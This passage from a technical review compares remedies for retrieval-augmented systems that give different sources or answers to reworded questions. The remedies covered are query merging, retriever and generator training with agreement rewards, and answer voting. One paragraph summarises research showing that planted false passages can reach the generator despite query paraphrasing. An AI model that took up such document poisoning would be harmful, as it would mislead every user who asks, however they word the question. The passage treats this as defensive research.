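The gains were much less clear in the Dell test, which merged the original question with one machine-written rewrite. The right article appeared in the final top ten for about 51% of questions without merging and 44 to 48% with it. Merging put the right article in the top three slightly more often, but the largest gain was 4.35 percentage points (five of 115 questions) and was not statistically significant. Retrieval took about 21% longer, and writing the extra query added almost a second.

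One reason is that the two searches found mostly different passages. Their top tens shared about three passages under the cautious prompt and only one under the others, so a merged list of ten had to leave out many passages that the original question had found. Medrano and colleagues report that the new passages often repeated the same information or gave partly conflicting advice. Reranking a longer list may not solve this. *The Fusion Tax* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that rerankers become less effective as the number of candidates grows.

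The earlier studies also had two advantages. They merged queries written by many different people, and they compared the results with simpler search systems that had more room to improve.

Merging should in principle make evidence sets more alike across users, but none of these experiments measured whether it does. If two users' systems each average the scores from several independently chosen wordings, the typical difference between their scores shrinks with the square root of the number of wordings, so four wordings would halve it. But a model that writes variants of the user's own query won't choose them independently, so the reduction will probably be smaller.

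### Training the retriever

In dense retrieval, the inconsistency arises because two wordings of one question get different vectors, and training can bring those vectors closer together. Halving the distance between them also halves the gap that the earlier bound requires at the cut-off.

The first methods dealt with misspellings. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas added misspelt questions to the training data and a term to the loss that pulls each one's vector towards the vector of the correctly spelt original. Zhuang and Zuccon had the retriever score the same passages for the clean and the misspelt query, and penalised it when the two sets of scores differed. They also replaced BERT's tokenizer with a network that reads each word letter by letter, so that "infromation" no longer breaks into four unrelated fragments.

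Both methods keep the usual training objective, which trains the retriever to rank the right passage above the others. Without it, the retriever could satisfy the new term by giving every query the same vector, and would then return the same passages whatever the question.

The same approach can work for paraphrases, but the two phrasings in each training pair have to mean the same thing. If a developer included the earlier pair of "durable medical equipment" and "sustainable medical equipment", the retriever would learn to ignore a difference that matters. Misspellings are safer because a program can produce them without changing what the user meant. Li and colleagues point out that altering one word affects a short query much more than a long one, so making one change per query produces much harder training examples from short queries. So far, newer retrievers have improved more on misspellings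 than on synonyms.

Training the retriever doesn't make searches slower, but the developer has to run the training and, if it changes how the model encodes documents, encode the whole collection again. It also doesn't make the generator any less sensitive to wording.

### Training the generator

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* introduces a method that trains the generator to give the same answer to different paraphrases. It adapts a common form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For each training question, the method works as follows:

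1. A larger language model writes n paraphrases. The researchers used six.
2. The retriever finds documents for each paraphrase separately, so the generator has to cope with different evidence.
3. The generator samples g answers to each paraphrase. With g set to four, this makes 24 answers.
4. Each answer earns a reward for resembling the answers to the other paraphrases.
5. Training raises the probability of answers that earned more than the average for their paraphrase and lowers the probability of the rest.

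If oᵢⱼ is the j-th answer to paraphrase i, its reward is

rᵢⱼ = 1/((n − 1)g) × Σ sim(oᵢⱼ, oᵤₘ), summed over every answer m to every other paraphrase u ≠ i

The function sim is BLEU, based on single words for short answers and on word pairs for long ones. Comparing each answer with every answer to the other paraphrases would take 6 × 5 × 4² = 480 comparisons per question. The researchers instead compared each answer with one answer to each of three other paraphrases, which takes 72.

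An invented example shows the effect. Three paraphrases ask where someone was born, and the generator samples two answers to each:

| Paraphrase | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Vienna | Graz |
| B | Vienna | Vienna |
| C | Vienna | Linz |

For paraphrase A, "Vienna" matches three of the four answers to B and C, so its reward is 0.75. "Graz" matches none and gets 0. Training therefore makes "Vienna" more likely and "Graz" less likely, whichever is correct.

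For questions with short answers, the researchers added a second, equally weighted reward for matching the correct answer. For the long-answer set ELI5, they rewarded only agreement and added a small penalty for drifting from the original model. The next table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B before and after training, as percentages. Accuracy means an exact match, except on ELI5, where a language model judged it. The last column is the difference between the previous two.

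| Question set | Accuracy | Answers agree, documents vary | Answers agree, same documents | Disagreement added when documents vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56 → 77 | 77.8 → 91.3 | 88.5 → 93.0 | 10.7 → 1.7 |
| HotpotQA | 37 → 45 | 62.5 → 73.6 | 71.9 → 88.2 | 9.4 → 14.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 28 → 39 | 65.5 → 77.8 | 76.4 → 95.5 | 10.9 → 17.7 |
| MuSiQue | 8 → 23 | 48.2 → 72.3 | 69.7 → 92.7 | 21.5 → 20.4 |
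| ELI5 | 74 → 78 | 62.8 → 72.7 | 74.2 → 80.8 | 11.4 → 8.1 |

Accuracy and agreement both rose on every set. On the three multi-step sets, most of the variation in how the generator read the documents disappeared, and at least 88% of answer pairs agreed when the documents were the same. But the method doesn't change the retriever, so two users can still get different sources even when their answers match. Differences in the documents now account for more than half of the remaining disagreement on those three sets. The paper proposes training the retriever and generator together as a next step.

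Some of the improvement came from training on correct answers. On MuSiQue, ordinary fine-tuning on paraphrased questions and their answers reached 22% accuracy and 69.3% agreement, only slightly less than the new method. On TriviaQA, however, the same fine-tuning reduced accuracy from 56% to 24%. The paraphrases came from a single model, so the gains may be smaller for questions that people write.

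### Can rewarding agreement entrench errors?

The agreement reward favours the most common answer, even if it is wrong. Suppose a model answers a question correctly for two of five wordings and gives the same wrong answer for the other three. Training on agreement could lead it to give that wrong answer for all five.

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) describes an extreme case in a model without retrieval that answers yes-or-no questions about medical images. When training rewarded only agreement between paraphrases, the model learned to answer "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell to chance. When training also rewarded correct answers, the share of paraphrases that reversed an answer fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, with no significant change in accuracy (84.2% to 82.3%).

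The RAG method did not collapse like this. The consistency-rewards study tested each reward alone on TriviaQA with the smaller model Qwen-2.5-3B. Relaxed match counts a response as correct if it contains the right answer.

| Training | Exact match | Relaxed match | Answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 | 58.0 | 73.0 |
| Reward for agreement only | 51.5 | 59.0 | 79.0 |
| Reward for accuracy only | 54.0 | 60.4 | 75.0 |
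| Both rewards | 60.0 | 68.0 | 81.8 |

Rewarding agreement alone raised exact match by 9.5 points but relaxed match by only 1. The model had mostly learned to phrase answers in the expected form, and few additional answers were correct. On average, rewarding agreement didn't make the model less accurate. Adding the accuracy reward raised relaxed match by another 9 points, a real gain in correct answers.

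Errors can still become more consistent without changing an average, because questions that became consistently right may offset others that became consistently wrong. The MuSiQue results suggest that agreement on wrong answers did increase. Before training, 48.2% of Llama's answer pairs agreed, and 12% of its answers were correct by relaxed match. So at most 12% of pairs could agree on a correct answer, and between 36% and 48% agreed on a wrong one. After training, 72.3% of pairs agreed and 25% of answers were correct, so at least 47% of pairs agreed on a wrong answer. These limits assume that the model was about as accurate on the paraphrases as on the original questions.

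The trained model was right about twice as often, but its errors probably also became more stable across rewordings. Someone who doubts a wrong answer and asks again in different words is therefore less likely to see it change, which would have been a useful warning.

### Comparing answers before replying

A system can also do this check itself, without any training. Sun and colleagues retrieve one pool of documents and have a model write four paraphrases of the question. For each of the five wordings, a reranker picks the best documents from the pool, and the generator quotes a supporting passage and answers from it. A second model then estimates, for every wording, the probability that each answer and its quotation are valid. With μ as an answer's average probability and Var as its variance across the wordings, the score is

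S = μ − 0.5 × μ × Var

The answer with the highest score wins. Suppose one answer gets 0.9 for all five wordings, while another gets 1.0 for four and 0.5 for the fifth. Both average 0.9, but the second has a variance of 0.04, which lowers its score to 0.882, so the stable answer narrowly wins. The variance term can decide close cases like this one, but the score depends mostly on the average.

With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, exact match rose from 49.2% under ordinary RAG to 59.7% on TriviaQA, and from 12.3% to 32.6% on MuSiQue. Most of this gain didn't come from comparing wordings. When the researchers scored each answer only against the wording that had produced it, exact match fell by 0.8 points on TriviaQA and 1.5 on MuSiQue. Removing the instruction to quote evidence first lowered it by 15.9 and 8.6 points, but that instruction also asked for a concise answer, which helps with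 exact match.

The comparison with simple voting was more useful. Choosing the most common of the same five answers scored 58.2% on TriviaQA and 27.0% on MuSiQue, while the full method scored 60.4% and 32.9% in that run. Like the agreement reward, voting favors a wrong answer when it is the most common one. Checking answers against quoted evidence can reject such an error if the evidence is sound.

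Sun and colleagues didn't test whether two users with different wordings would get the same answer. Their method searches for documents before paraphrasing, so it can't recover a passage that the user's wording missed. It needs only one search, but it makes six calls to a generating model instead of one, plus 25 short scoring passes. The five answers can be generated in parallel, which limits the delay but doesn't reduce the computation.

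Instead of choosing an answer, the system could tell the user that its answers disagree and show the sources for each. This would make the inconsistency visible but not remove it. The warning could also appear too often to be useful. In the untrained Llama system, 22.2% of answer pairs for TriviaQA disagreed. If any of a question's five answers differs from the others, at least four of the ten pairs disagree, so a warning for any disagreement would appear on between 22 and 56% of questions. On MuSiQue it would appear on at least half. Users might soon ignore it, and they would get no warning when all five answers shared an error.

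Security researchers have also tried paraphrasing questions to stop planted documents from reaching the generator. An attacker who writes a false passage for one exact question might fail if the system rewords the question before searching. Zou, Geng and colleagues found this defence insufficient in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). A passage that matches the meaning of a question tends to match its paraphrases too. A retriever that treats paraphrases alike could make the problem worse by delivering the planted passage to everyone who asks, however they word the question.

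### Choosing between the remedies

The remedies act on different parts of the system, so the best choice depends on whether users need the same sources, the same answer or only a warning.

| Remedy | What becomes more stable | What can still vary | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting to a standard form | The documents, if both wordings get the same rewrite | The rewrite itself | One model call before the search, and possible loss of meaning |
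| Merging live searches | The documents, partly | The choice of variants, and how the generator reads the question | Extra searches and a model call |
| Stored merged rankings | The documents for familiar needs | Results for new or wrongly matched needs | A query log and up to about 5% more search time |
| Training the retriever | The query vectors, and so the documents | How the generator reads the question | Training, and often encoding the collection again |
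| Training the generator | The answers | The documents | Training on many sampled answers, with no added delay for users |
| Choosing among several answers | Possibly the answer, though nobody has tested this across users | The document pool | Six generating calls and 25 scoring passes |
| Warning about disagreement | Nothing | Everything, but visibly | Several answers per question, and the user's attention |

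A company that must show every customer the same policy page needs to stabilise retrieval, because a trained generator could give matching answers that cite different pages. For short factual answers, generator training has the best measured results and doesn't slow responses for users, but developers need both paraphrases and correct answers to train on. Developers who have neither the data nor access to the model's weights can still correct spelling, keep the original query alongside any rewrite, and require quoted evidence.

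Some of the remedies also work against each other. A warning catches wrong answers only if they change with the wording, and training a generator to give consistent answers to paraphrases makes its answers change less. A developer who wants both should check how many of the trained system's wrong answers still trigger the warning.
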